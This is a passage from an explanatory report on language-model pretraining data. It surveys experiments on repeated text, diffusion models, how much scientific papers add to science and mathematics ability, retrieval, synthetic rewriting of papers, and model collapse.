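### Hiding words and diffusion models

Another way to prevent memorisation is to make each pass over the text different. A diffusion language model learns to fill in words that the training program hides at random, so its task changes each time it sees the same page. Ordinary language models, called autoregressive, instead predict each word from the ones before it. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) applied the effective-data formula to both kinds of model and argued that diffusion models get more from repeated text.

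Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, suspected that the earlier comparison of diffusion and ordinary models was unfair to ordinary models because it used weak weight decay. They trained both kinds on 100 million tokens. With 257 million parameters and standard weight decay, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88, which reproduced the earlier result. Much stronger weight decay lowered the loss to 3.48 for the diffusion model and 3.42 for the ordinary one. The two were also comparable at 140 million and 664 million parameters. The diffusion figures are upper limits on the true loss, so the ordinary model's slightly lower figure does not mean that it was better.

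Most of diffusion's reported advantage therefore seems to have come from poor settings for the ordinary models. But randomly hiding tokens also helped ordinary models. Xu and colleagues trained them to predict the next token on two copies of each passage, one clean and one with some tokens hidden. Combined with strong weight decay, this gave a lower loss than strong weight decay alone at every model size from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

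The largest model improved from 3.347 to 3.317, and its accuracy on SciQ, a set of school science questions, rose by 2.2 points. Xu and colleagues estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much distinct text. It requires two predictions for every passage, so it makes sense only for a developer that has more compute than it has text to use it on.

The experiments also revealed a problem with the original loss equation. It adds the effects of finite model size and finite text separately, which implies that a shortage of text raises the loss by the same amount in every model. Xu and colleagues found that the increase was greater in larger models, even when they tuned the training for each one. Their replacement equation, SoftQ, links the two effects and fitted the results better. This is another reason to doubt that a developer with fixed text could get the full 88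 percent from a larger model alone.

### Sparse training and cheaper changes

Wu and colleagues kept many of the model's parameters at zero during training and regularly changed which ones, which is a different method from a mixture of experts. They did 500 training runs, with up to 16 passes over the text. With half the parameters at zero, R* rose from 4.4 to 6.9. By the effective-data formula, eight passes over a text are then worth as much as 5.4 times that amount of distinct text, up from 4.5 times.

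The saving in compute was larger. At the best level of sparsity, Wu and colleagues needed 8 to 10 times fewer training operations to match the accuracy of ordinary models. That helps more with a shortage of chips than with a shortage of text. They fitted their equation to models equivalent to ordinary ones with at most 1.92 billion parameters, and checked it on equivalents of up to 7.68 billion.

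Some improvements require almost no extra resources. Chai and Xiong compared training runs that repeated the same text the same number of times but in different orders. Repeating each portion several times in a row raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte compared with going through the whole dataset before repeating any of it. They also tried splitting words into different tokens on each pass. This made models worse at four passes or fewer but lowered the loss by 0.154 bits per byte at 16 passes, so it is useful mainly to developers who have to repeat their text many times.

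The gains from these methods cannot be multiplied, since most of them reduce the same overfitting. If training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, the largest gain, 5.17-fold from strong regularization and ensembles, would equal just under two years of growth. The 1.3-fold gain from hiding words would equal less than four months. Kim and colleagues' fits suggest that their gain persists with more text, but they measured it on 200 million tokens, about 200,000 times fewer than in the example run.

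## Does more scientific text make a model better at science and mathematics?

More scientific text clearly makes models better at medicine. Research papers help much less with mathematics, at least on the school and competition problems that most tests use. Web pages about mathematics help a great deal. The form of the text also matters, and raw papers have done worse in experiments than their reputation suggests.

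### Minerva and Galactica

The best-known early evidence comes from Minerva, which Lewkowycz and colleagues made by further training PaLM models on equal shares of arXiv papers and mathematical web pages, plus 5 percent general text. They tested models of three sizes before and after this training. The tests were MATH (12,000 competition-level problems from middle-school and high-school mathematics), 272 undergraduate problems from MIT courses, and the science and mathematics questions in MMLU.

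| Parameters | Extra training tokens | MATH | MIT course problems | MMLU science and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 164 billion | 1.5% → 14.1% | 1.5% → 7.7% | 22.0% → 35.6% |
| 62 billion | 109 billion | 4.4% → 27.6% | 5.9% → 12.9% | 39.1% → 53.9% |
| 540 billion | 26 billion | 8.8% → 33.6% | 7.1% → 17.6% | 58.7% → 63.9% |

The smallest Minerva outscored a PaLM model more than 60 times its size on MATH, so most of the gain must come from the content of the text rather than from extra computation. The papers' contribution is harder to estimate, because every model in the table trained on both papers and web pages. Some of the gain may also come from notation, since MATH problems use LaTeX and Google's engineers preserved the web pages' formulas, which ordinary cleaning often destroys.

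Memorised answers don't seem to explain the scores. Lewkowycz and colleagues took 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model had answered correctly and with high confidence, and found none of them among the closest matches in the web pages it was trained on. Changing the wording or the numbers in 20 problems did not clearly lower the model's accuracy either. Further training on MATH's practice problems helped PaLM but not Minerva, which suggests that Minerva had already learned the same things from the technical text.

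Galactica is closer to a test of papers alone. Taylor and colleagues trained it on 106 billion tokens, 83 percent of them from papers, and its scores kept improving as they repeated the text over several passes. The 120-billion-parameter version scored 20.4 percent on MATH, compared with 8.8 percent for the largest PaLM. On recalling equations, Galactica scored 68.2 percent, compared with 49.0 percent for GPT-3. It also got record scores on two sets of medical questions.

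But the 62-billion-parameter Minerva, about half Galactica's size, scored 7 points higher on MATH after training on equal shares of papers and web pages. Galactica's training set also included 0.4 billion tokens of questions and prompts, some with step-by-step solutions, so its score may not be due to papers alone.

Galactica's most public failure was its unreliability. Meta put a demonstration online in November 2022 and withdrew it three days later, after users had posted many examples of false text in the style of a scientific paper. Taylor and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a model that stores knowledge in its parameters can blend separate pieces of information.

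### Papers compared with web pages

In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the two kinds of text separately. They started from a general model with 1.3 billion parameters and trained a separate copy on each of several datasets, for 150 billion tokens per copy. GSM8K is a set of school word problems.

| Dataset | Main contents | Distinct tokens | Approximate passes | GSM8K | MATH |
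|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | | | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| MathPile | Over 85% arXiv papers | 8.9 billion | 17 | 2.7% | 3.3% |
| ArXiv-RedPajama | arXiv papers | 28.0 billion | 5 | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| OpenWebMath | Web pages | 13.6 billion | 11 | 11.5% | 8.9% |
| Proof-Pile-2 | Web pages, papers and code | 51.9 billion | 3 | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| DeepSeekMath Corpus | Web pages | 120.2 billion | 1 | 23.8% | 13.6% |

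Training on papers made almost no difference, while every dataset with a large share of web pages at least tripled the GSM8K score. Repetition does not explain this, because the model improved after about 11 passes through OpenWebMath but not after about 5 through ArXiv-RedPajama.

Shao and colleagues then tried a stronger model with 7 billion parameters that had already been trained on computer code. After training on 40 billion tokens from ArXiv-RedPajama, or about one and a half passes through the dataset, its MATH score fell from 12.5 to 11.1 percent. Its success rate at writing proofs that the program Isabelle could check fell from 21.7 to 11.9 percent.

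These experiments test papers under less favorable conditions than normal training would, because the models trained on almost nothing else and may have lost other skills. On the four-option MMLU science questions, the small model's score fell from 19.5 to 9.0 percent after it trained on ArXiv-RedPajama. Guessing would give 25 percent, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer. Shao and colleagues warn that they did not test larger models or papers mixed with other text. They still made arXiv 10 percent of the 500 billion tokens for their final model.

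That final model had 7 billion parameters and scored 36.2 percent on MATH, beating a Minerva model 77 times its size. Mathematical web pages made up 56 percent of its training text. To find them, Shao and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise pages like those in OpenWebMath and ran it over Common Crawl. On websites where it had selected more than 10 percent of the pages, they identified the mathematical parts by hand and added the pages it had missed to its training examples. After four rounds of this process, they had 35.5 million pages.

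Mathematical web pages are also limited, although developers have kept finding more of them. Minerva's set had 17.5 billion tokens in 2022, and MegaMath, a 2025 collection, has 264 billion tokens of web pages. Better searching explains most of that growth, but repeated searches eventually find few new pages. Shao and colleagues found that they had already collected nearly 98 percent of the pages from their fourth round of searching in the third round.

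### Why papers might teach so little

One simple explanation is that the tests are too easy for scientific papers to help. A forum answer about slopes prepares a model for a question about the slope of a line much better than a paper on the cohomology of moduli spaces does. If so, papers might still help with research-level problems, which GSM8K and MATH don't include.

Papers also leave out much of the reasoning behind their results. Taylor and colleagues point out that people do the smaller steps in their heads because writing them all down would be long and tedious. A model has trouble filling these gaps because it does a limited amount of computation before each token. If a paper goes straight from an assumption to a result that took the author two pages of algebra, the model cannot redo the algebra while predicting the result. It may learn only which results tend to follow which assumptions.

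Papers also assume a lot of background knowledge, and unlike textbooks and homework sites, they rarely set a problem and then solve it in full, as most tests require.

If missing steps are the cause, adding them should help. In *Unfolding Scientific Papers into Multi-Turn Generation Trajectories for Continued Pre-Training*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model reconstruct the plans and decisions behind 1.8 million arXiv papers. Training on the expanded papers improved writing and the reading of long documents compared with training on the plain papers, but the researchers claim only that it preserved general reasoning.

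### Adding science to a model that has none

The largest controlled test is more favourable to scientific text, at least when the text is heavily processed. In *Data Darwinism Part I*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters from scratch on 930 billion tokens of web pages, mathematics and code, leaving out scientific books and papers. They then trained two copies of each model on another 600 billion tokens. One copy continued with the same mix, and for the other they replaced half the mix with scientific text, using twice as much from papers as from books.

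Raw scientific text, which software had read from scanned PDFs and filtered but did not correct, made almost no difference. It did not help even on questions that a language model had written from similar books and papers. When a language model removed clutter and repaired broken equations, the average score rose 0.38 points over the baseline. When a model also wrote out missing steps and explained terms in the papers, the total gain was 1.36 points.

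In the main experiment, which used the fully processed text, the smaller model gained an average of 2.12 points across 21 tests and the larger one gained 2.95. The table lists some of the larger model's results.

| Test | Same mix as before | Half scientific text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written from unseen papers | 41.6% | 52.2% | +10.6 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 38.8% | 45.8% | +7.0 |
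| MMLU-Pro, science and engineering | 20.7% | 25.1% | +4.4 |
| MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) | 37.2% | 41.4% | +4.2 |
| GSM8K | 46.0% | 48.4% | +2.4 |
| SciBench (university science problems) | 6.5% | 7.4% | +0.8 |
| MATH | 20.7% | 20.4% | −0.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 28.7% | 27.3% | −1.4 |

The contrast between medicine and mathematics fits what Shao and colleagues found, although the MATH result is slightly more favorable to scientific text than it looks. The MATH score hardly changed even though replacing half of the mix also halved the mathematical web text, from about 51 billion tokens to 26 billion. The GPQA result means little because both models scored close to the 25 percent they would get by guessing. The 10.6-point gain probably overstates the benefit, since the questions came from the same collection as the training text.

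The advantage of scientific text kept growing throughout the 600 billion tokens. It also persisted in a model that had more general pretraining. With the smaller model, scientific text added 0.98 points after 930 billion tokens of general pretraining and 0.76 points after 4 trillion.

For a forecast, the main weakness of this experiment is that it compares a model trained on no scientific books or papers with one trained on 300 billion tokens of them. The leading developers have probably used far more than that already, and they want to know what more would add. One of the few results on that question is discouraging. Hong and colleagues found that training ScholarBERT on more scientific text often improved its extraction of information from papers by less than 1 percent. But ScholarBERT was a small model of an older type, and the task is narrow.

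### Taking a subject away

Experiments that remove a subject's text give stronger evidence that this text matters. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content from pretraining text and trained models of very different sizes on the rest. For the largest models, this reduced medical ability as much as a 7,000-fold cut in compute would. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, a 7,000-fold increase would take more than six years. The effect was greater in larger models, so a developer can't expect scale to make up for a missing subject.

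However, Rathi and Radford removed medical tokens wherever they occurred. A developer who lacked only medical journals would still have health websites, encyclopedias and textbooks, and would lose far less.

Removing text on a subject also seems to harm a model only in that subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text on a narrow set of biology topics did not affect the models' general capabilities. Conversely, general text does not always help with a specialised subject. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (2020) reports that a small model trained only on PubMed abstracts did no worse on biomedical tasks than one first trained on general text. That model only classified and labelled text, though, and a model that has to write answers needs much more general language skill.

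### Worked solutions late in training

Many developers now add a stage called mid-training, in which a pretrained model trains on a smaller amount of carefully chosen text. *PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven models with 3 billion to 24 billion parameters, using about 27 billion tokens for each. When an 8-billion-parameter model from IBM's Granite family trained on only general text and mathematics in this stage, its average mathematics score rose from 9.0 to 36.4 percent, but its score on GPQA-Diamond, the most reliable part of GPQA, fell from 22.6 to 17.3 percent.

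Adding science data in mid-training had its main effect later, when Runwal and colleagues trained the models further with reinforcement learning. Models trained on this data then gained 17 to 28 points on GPQA-Diamond. Varying the mix of problems used in reinforcement learning changed scores by less than 2 points.

The science data came from two sets of worked reasoning, written mostly by other models and totaling 1.15 billion tokens, and included no papers. Qin and colleagues used about 260 times as many tokens of scientific text without a clear gain on GPQA. The two results aren't directly comparable, since Qin and colleagues did no reinforcement learning, but they suggest that a small amount of text in the right form can help more on science tests than a large amount of ordinary scientific writing.

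Experiments on fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training on example questions and answers, also favour quality over volume:

- In *OpenThoughts* (2025), models that trained on science questions from the best two sources averaged 44.8 percent on science tests, while models that trained on questions from 16 sources averaged 40.3 percent.
- *MegaScience* (2025) describes a set of questions and answers taken from textbooks. Models averaged 58.3 percent after training on answers that another model had refined, but 13.2 percent when the researchers skipped the refining.
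- For physics, *Scientific Logicality Enriched Methodology for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that choosing solutions with more logical reasoning was a more effective strategy than adding more solutions.

All of these models had already been pretrained, probably on a great deal of scientific text. Fine-tuning may mainly train a model to use what it has already learned, so these results do not show that developers could have left the papers out of pretraining.

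### Facts and methods

A textbook chapter on enzymes contains facts, such as which enzyme breaks down which molecule, and methods, such as how to work out a reaction rate. A model can learn a method from any of thousands of examples, but it can learn a fact only from a text that states or implies it. A shortage of papers should therefore hurt a model's recall of facts more than its reasoning.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for this difference in two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones for each model, and a sample of 5 million documents from the pretraining data. For every question and document, they estimated how much the document had changed the probability of the model's answer. Measuring this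 directly would require retraining the model without each document, so they used influence functions, which approximate the effect from how the document and the answer would each change the model's parameters. To check the method, they removed the documents with the highest estimated influence from a fine-tuning set and retrained a model. Its accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

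The answer to a factual question appeared in one of the 500 most influential documents 55 percent of the time for the smaller model and 30 percent for the larger one. The answer to a mathematical question almost never appeared in those documents, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. The same documents tended to influence many mathematical questions of one type, such as those about slopes, and they often showed how to solve the problem with a formula or computer code. Individual documents also had less influence on mathematical answers than on factual ones, so leaving some of them out of the training text affects a model's mathematical answers less.

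Whether a model can recall a fact depends heavily on how many of its training documents mention it. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) counted the pretraining documents relevant to each question in a trivia test. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 percent of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55 percent when there were around 10,000. Many scientific findings appear in one paper and a handful of others that cite it, which puts them at the bottom of this range.

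Minerva's mistakes also suggest that facts matter little in school mathematics. Lewkowycz and colleagues examined 201 problems that the 62-billion-parameter model solved and the 8-billion-parameter model did not. The smaller model made reasoning errors in 82 and calculation errors in 70. It used a false fact in 16 and invented a mathematical object in 4, together about a tenth of the total.

The distinction between facts and methods is less clear than these results suggest. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which models multiplied more accurately when the numbers in the problem were common in the training text, so frequency also affects how well models apply methods. Ruis and colleagues tested only arithmetic, slopes and linear equations, which many web pages explain. A proof technique that appears in a dozen papers may be as hard for a model to learn as a rare fact.

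### What this means for each field

Each missing paper should do the most harm in biology and medicine, because so much of these subjects is specific facts about genes, drugs and diseases. The 7-point gain on MedQA fits this. Another medical result suggests that facts and reasoning both matter. In *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter model was 2.7 points more accurate when fine-tuned on answers with reasoning than on answers alone, and basing that reasoning on medical Wikipedia articles added another 3.3 points.

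Chemistry probably falls in between. A model can learn general rules for how reactions proceed, but the yield of a particular reaction with a particular catalyst may appear in only one paper. This is an inference from the subject, because none of the experiments above added or removed chemistry text alone.

Physics relies more on methods, since a few laws cover many problems and university courses explain them thoroughly. More papers should therefore do little to help a model solve textbook problems. Experimental physics is closer to chemistry, because a model has to learn how a particular detector or alloy behaves from a report about it.

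The clearest evidence is for mathematics, and it suggests that running out of papers has little effect on how well models solve competition problems. Computer code can supply part of the training. Shao and colleagues trained one version of a small model on 400 billion tokens of code and another on as much general text, then trained both on the same mathematical text. The version that started with code scored 15.3 percent on the MATH benchmark, and the other scored 14.4 percent. Research mathematics could be different because it often requires knowing rare facts, such as that someone proved a certain lemma in 1987.

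### Looking papers up instead

A model can also use a paper it has never trained on. In retrieval, a search system finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's context, which is the text the model can read while it answers. At 10,000 tokens per paper, a context of 1 million tokens holds about 100 papers.

Retrieval should help most with rare facts, where a shortage of training text hurts most. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval made accuracy depend much less on how many relevant documents a model had trained on. Taylor and colleagues wanted to see how much a model could store without retrieval, but they still expected that even larger models would need it for details such as the sequence of a particular protein.

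Finding the right paper is part of the difficulty, and training on the literature seems to help a model identify what to search for. Galactica predicted which paper a passage should cite more accurately than search systems tuned for that purpose. Search systems have improved since 2022, but a model still has to give them the right query.

The model also has to understand what it finds. *SciMDR* (2026) describes a dataset for teaching models to answer questions about whole scientific papers, including their figures. A model trained on questions, answers and the reasoning between them scored 49.1 on the accompanying test, but 16.9 when the researchers left out the reasoning. Training on longer passages also helped in Qin and colleagues' experiments, where a model trained on passages of up to 32,000 tokens eventually scored 0.80 points higher on average than one limited to 4,000.

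Retrieval does not get around paywalls, because a search system needs access to papers just as a training set does. A university or company can, however, connect a model to journals it already subscribes to. Retrieval is also better at answering specific questions than at finding connections nobody has asked about. A search can find the five papers a researcher may need to learn what one gene does. But if the useful idea is in another field, under a name the model has never seen, nothing may prompt the model to search for it.

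## Rewriting and generating scientific text with models

A developer that has run out of new papers to train on can have a language model write more text about the same subjects. In experiments, training on this text works better than repeating the original papers, especially when it explains what they leave out. But rewriting a paper adds no new measurements, so it makes up for only part of a shortage.

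### How developers make synthetic text

The developer first chooses a source, usually one that is reliable but scarce or hard to learn from. It then instructs a model, called the generator, to paraphrase passages from the source, explain them, turn them into questions and answers, or fill in missing steps. Software filters out bad results, such as passages that repeat themselves or contradict the source. Finally, the developer mixes the new text with human writing and trains another model, the student, on the mixture.

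Language models tend to cut long documents short when rewriting them. For *Kimi K2*, Moonshot AI therefore split documents into pieces, had a model rewrite each piece in order with the surrounding text as context, and joined the results. Moonshot AI then compared the meaning of each rewritten passage with that of the original.

In rewriting, a model is given a source text and must keep its information. In free generation, it gets only a topic or a short prompt, and the content comes from what it learned in training. Filling in the missing steps of a paper's derivation falls between the two, because the model is given the assumptions and the result but has to supply the algebra that connects them.

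### One paper in four versions

In a hypothetical chemistry paper of 8,000 tokens, a reaction runs four times as fast at 320 kelvin as at 300. The paper gives the activation energy, which measures how strongly the reaction's speed depends on temperature, as 55 kilojoules per mole, but leaves out the calculation. The methods section mentions that the second batch of catalyst was damp, and a later section mentions that the slowest runs used the second batch.

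| Version | Tokens | What it might contain | New to the student? | New to the world? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 8,000 | The reaction is four times faster at 320 kelvin than at 300 | Yes, unless it learned this from the original | No |
| Explanation | 20,000 | The standard equation for reaction speed, and the steps that lead to 55 | The steps may be, but the equation is in most chemistry textbooks | No |
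| Questions and answers | 4,000 | At 310 kelvin, the reaction should run about twice as fast as at 300 | Probably | No, it follows from the equation |
| Notes linking separate facts | 8,000 | The slowest runs used damp catalyst | Probably | No, though readers may have missed it |

The length of the explanation is realistic. In the dataset Qin and colleagues built for *Data Darwinism*, cleaned papers average about 8,200 tokens, and a different set of papers with added explanations averages about 20,500. The other lengths are guesses.

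The four versions contain 40,000 tokens, five times as many as the original, but no new measurements. A generator could also add the same equation's prediction that the reaction would run 256 times as fast at 400 kelvin, but only an experiment can show whether the catalyst survives at that temperature.

The extra tokens can still be valuable, because models are better at recalling facts that many documents mention.

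### Rewriting compared with repetition

Moonshot AI tested rewriting on an early version of Kimi K2. It trained the model on the same encyclopedia text in three ways and measured its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Accuracy was 23.76 percent after ten passes through the original text, 27.39 percent after ten passes through a single rewritten version, and 28.94 percent after one pass through each of ten different rewritten versions.

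The first rewrite therefore brought most of the gain, and the other nine added about 1.5 points. When Moonshot AI applied the method to other large collections, it rewrote each at most twice. It also rewrote mathematical documents in the style of study notes and translated mathematics from other languages into English, but reported no measured gain for either. Unlike the other methods, translation can add facts that no English source contains.

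Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, studied a much more severe shortage. They had 265 articles and short books, totaling 1.3 million tokens, and wanted Llama 3 8B to answer questions about them from memory. The model initially scored 39.49 percent on a four-option test, and training it on the original texts lowered its score. Training on paraphrases helped, but the gains slowed, and the researchers stopped after generating 38 million tokens of them.

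A method called EntiGraph did much better. GPT-4 listed the people, places and concepts in each document, then wrote about how each pair and each group of three were related. This produced 455 million tokens, 350 times the length of the originals, and training on this synthetic text raised accuracy to 56.22 percent. Each doubling of the synthetic text added roughly the same number of percentage points.

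Those facts were not simply GPT-4's own knowledge, because GPT-4 scored only 51.30 percent without the documents. Yang and colleagues argue that the method rearranges what the documents already contain. If one passage links A to B and another links B to C, a student trained on the originals may learn both links but never connect A to C. Their mathematical model treats the documents as a network of such links and gives the student's accuracy after t rounds of generation as:

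Accuracy ≈ p + C·(1 − Σ μₖ(1 − aₖ)ᵗ)

Here p is the share of links that the documents state, and C sets how many more a reader could work out from them. Some links are easier to find than others, so the sum runs over groups of links, where μₖ is group k's share of the links and aₖ is the chance of finding a given link from that group in one round. As t grows, the sum shrinks to zero and accuracy levels off at p + C. Generating more text cannot raise that ceiling, because the student can't learn links that can't be deduced from the documents.

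Retrieval did slightly better than EntiGraph. Llama 3 8B scored 60.35 percent with retrieval alone and 62.60 percent with both methods. The documents were fiction and journalism, so the result may not carry over to physics papers. Expanding the 35 billion tokens of arXiv papers in Galactica's training set 350 times would produce about 12 trillion tokens, a dataset most of the size of Kimi K2's entire training set, so a developer would more likely do this for a few subjects it cares about.

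### Which kinds of rewriting help

The broadest comparison of methods uses ordinary web pages. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. In the standard setup, half the tokens came from well-rated FineWeb pages and half from versions of such pages rewritten by Gemma 3 1B, a Google model with 1 billion parameters. Each model's score was its average over 12 tests.

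| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| FineWeb pages only | 11.82 |
| DCLM web pages only | 13.77 |
| Half rewritten in Wikipedia's style | 13.14 |
| Half rewritten as tutorials | 14.30 |
| Half rewritten as lists of common questions | 14.45 |
| Half rewritten as varied questions and answers | 14.58 |
| Half rewritten as tables with a question | 14.83 |
| Half rewritten as mathematical word problems | 15.31 |

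Training on pages paraphrased in Wikipedia's style worked better than training on the source pages, but did not beat training on DCLM, a better set of ordinary web pages. Formats that made the generator reorganise the content did beat DCLM, though probably in part because the rewritten text resembled the tests. With a different generator, the table format scored 18.72 points higher than DCLM on one reading test but lower on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. None of the 12 tests covers research-level science.

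Adding human text still helped. Models trained only on tutorials scored 12.32, about 2 points below those that also had original pages. Niklaus and colleagues varied the synthetic share from 10 to 90 percent. Every mixture beat the web baseline, and the best were 60 to 80 percent synthetic. In the lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, Nvidia researcher Tramel (2026) recommends a smaller synthetic share. He cites experiments by Kang and colleagues (2025) on more than 1,000 models, in which a mix of one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text made training 5 to 10 times faster. The best share probably depends on the kind of rewriting and on how researchers measure success.

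Rewriting can also make usable text that developers would normally throw away. Replacing half of the well-rated FineWeb pages with tutorials made from poorly rated ones raised the score from 11.82 to 12.99. Epoch AI's projection leaves out such text, so rewriting it could push back the date when public text runs out. Rewriting should help less with science, since pages about science already tend to pass the filters.

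### Rewriting research papers

The gains Qin and colleagues got from rewritten papers came from two steps, cleaning and explaining. To clean the papers, they split the text into 1,024-character pieces. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters, then deleted reference lists, page headers and scanning errors from each piece and repaired broken formulas. This shortened the text by 20 percent.

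For the explaining step, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B received longer pieces of 1,024 tokens. It had to turn phrases such as "it follows that" into full derivations, explain technical terms, and connect abstract ideas to familiar ones. Books were left out because they are less dense than papers and the process is expensive. This step produced 21.5 million explained papers totaling 440 billion tokens.

To measure the effect of the explanations alone, they trained a student with 3 billion parameters on cleaned and explained versions of the same papers. Explanations by GPT-OSS-120B raised the average score by 0.75 points, and explanations by Qwen3-235B raised it by 1.27. The scientific training text for a later model, described in *daVinci-LLM* (2026), includes explained papers from both generators.

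Niklaus and colleagues found, by contrast, that a larger generator was not always better. With the word-problem format, increasing the generator from 270 million to 1 billion parameters raised the student's score from 13.80 to 15.31, but a 27-billion-parameter generator gave only 14.76. The pattern was similar for students with up to 6.2 billion parameters. One exception was a complicated prompt that asked the generator to plan before rewriting, where 4 billion parameters worked better than 1 billion.

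This is probably because the two tasks need different abilities. A small model can turn a web page into a list of questions, but it can't reconstruct two pages of missing quantum mechanics. But the evidence for this explanation is thin. Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B come from different companies and differ in more than size. The gap between them is also only 0.52 points, and Niklaus and colleagues found that repeating a training run with different random choices changed their scores by 0.16 to 0.49.

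A more serious problem for forecasting is that the student may be learning from the generator as well as from the paper. Qwen3-235B is far larger than a student with 3 billion parameters and probably knows much more science. Qin and colleagues did not compare the explained papers with explanations that Qwen3-235B wrote without seeing any papers, so they cannot tell how much of the gain came from the papers and how much from the generator. A leading developer has no stronger model to write the explanations, so it may gain less from the same method.

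Qin and colleagues tried shares of scientific text from 15 to 100 percent and found that the best share depended on the goal. The average score across all tests was highest at 50 percent, but scores on questions written from similar books and papers kept rising up to 100 percent.

### Generating text without a source

Microsoft's Phi models are the best-known test of free generation. According to Tramel, phi-1 had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 7 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks. It scored 50.6 percent on HumanEval, a programming test, rivalling models ten times its size. The much larger Phi-4 trained on roughly 400 billion synthetic tokens, about 40 percent of its training text, and beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on GPQA and MATH.

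Free generation is harder than rewriting to extend to trillions of tokens, because someone has to decide what the generator should write about, and nobody can list everything a model ought to know. Tramel adds that the results tend to miss abilities that users expect but nobody thought to ask for, and that Microsoft went back to mixing in web text. Cosmopedia, a public attempt to copy the Phi approach, reached 25 billion tokens. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, models trained on Cosmopedia alone scored 10.33, well below the 13.77 for DCLM.

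Nvidia uses a compromise for science, in which a generator reads a passage, for example about the Diels–Alder reaction in organic chemistry, and writes a hard question inspired by it. A model then answers the question without seeing the passage, so it has to reason from what it learned in training. Tramel reports that 9 million such examples, at 4 to 8 percent of the training mix, raised scores in general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Nvidia sells the chips used for this work and Tramel's job is synthetic data, so his summary may be favourable.

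Free generation is of little use for rare facts. A model that never learned the yield of a particular reaction will either leave the number out or make one up.

### Model collapse

Some researchers worry that models will deteriorate as they train on more text from earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, and trained the next model on that. Over several generations, the models got worse at predicting real text and began to lose its rarer content. The damage was much smaller when a tenth of the original articles stayed in each generation's training data.

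A rare fact can be lost by chance alone. Suppose a fact appears in one of 10,000 documents, and a model writes 10,000 new ones, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of including it. There is a 37 percent chance that none of them includes it. If that happens, no later model in the chain can learn the fact. Such losses would be especially bad for science, where a finding may appear in only one paper.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't normally delete their old data. They trained a series of models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the earlier ones, the loss kept rising. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the loss stayed level or fell. To check whether size alone explained the benefit, they also tried a growing dataset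 of only synthetic stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

The error that builds up when models are trained on data generated by earlier models can be calculated for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If new data replace the old, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the hundredth model has 100 times the error of the first. If synthetic data are instead added to the original data, generation i adds only 1/i² as much error as the first, and the total stays below π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first model's error. If the dataset grows but is entirely synthetic, generation i adds about 1/i as much, so the total reaches 5.2 times the first model's error after 100 generations and keeps rising slowly.

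This is a good reply to the claim that collapse is inevitable, but it does not show that synthetic text is harmless. The main experiment used TinyStories as its "real" data, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote those stories, so even the "real" data were synthetic. In a separate experiment with images of faces, errors still rose slowly when data accumulated. An error that stays below a limit can also be larger than it would be with human data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which accumulating too much synthetic data made the final model worse than one trained only on real data.

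Fresh human data also help. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes collapse mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data and cites work in which adding new real data in every round prevented collapse.

Model collapse is a weak reason to expect scientific AI to stall, because developers keep their copies of arXiv and a model that rewrites a paper has the paper's rare facts in its input. A slower problem is that new human text will be harder to find as machine-written passages spread in new papers.

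### Errors and the cost of checking

A rewritten paper can repeat its source's mistakes or introduce new ones. If the original has a wrong constant, ten faithful rewrites add ten more copies of it to the training data. The generator can also drop a minus sign or misread a symbol, and a check that compares the general meaning of two passages could easily miss such errors. Rewriting a paper in short pieces adds to the risk, because a symbol may be defined outside the piece the generator is given.

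Added explanations are harder to check than paraphrases because the source does not contain them. A generator that has the correct result can still write a plausible derivation with a false step in the middle. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that experts must check the reasoning in this kind of text as well as the facts. Moonshot AI also lists factual accuracy and invented content among the unsolved problems of using synthetic text at scale.

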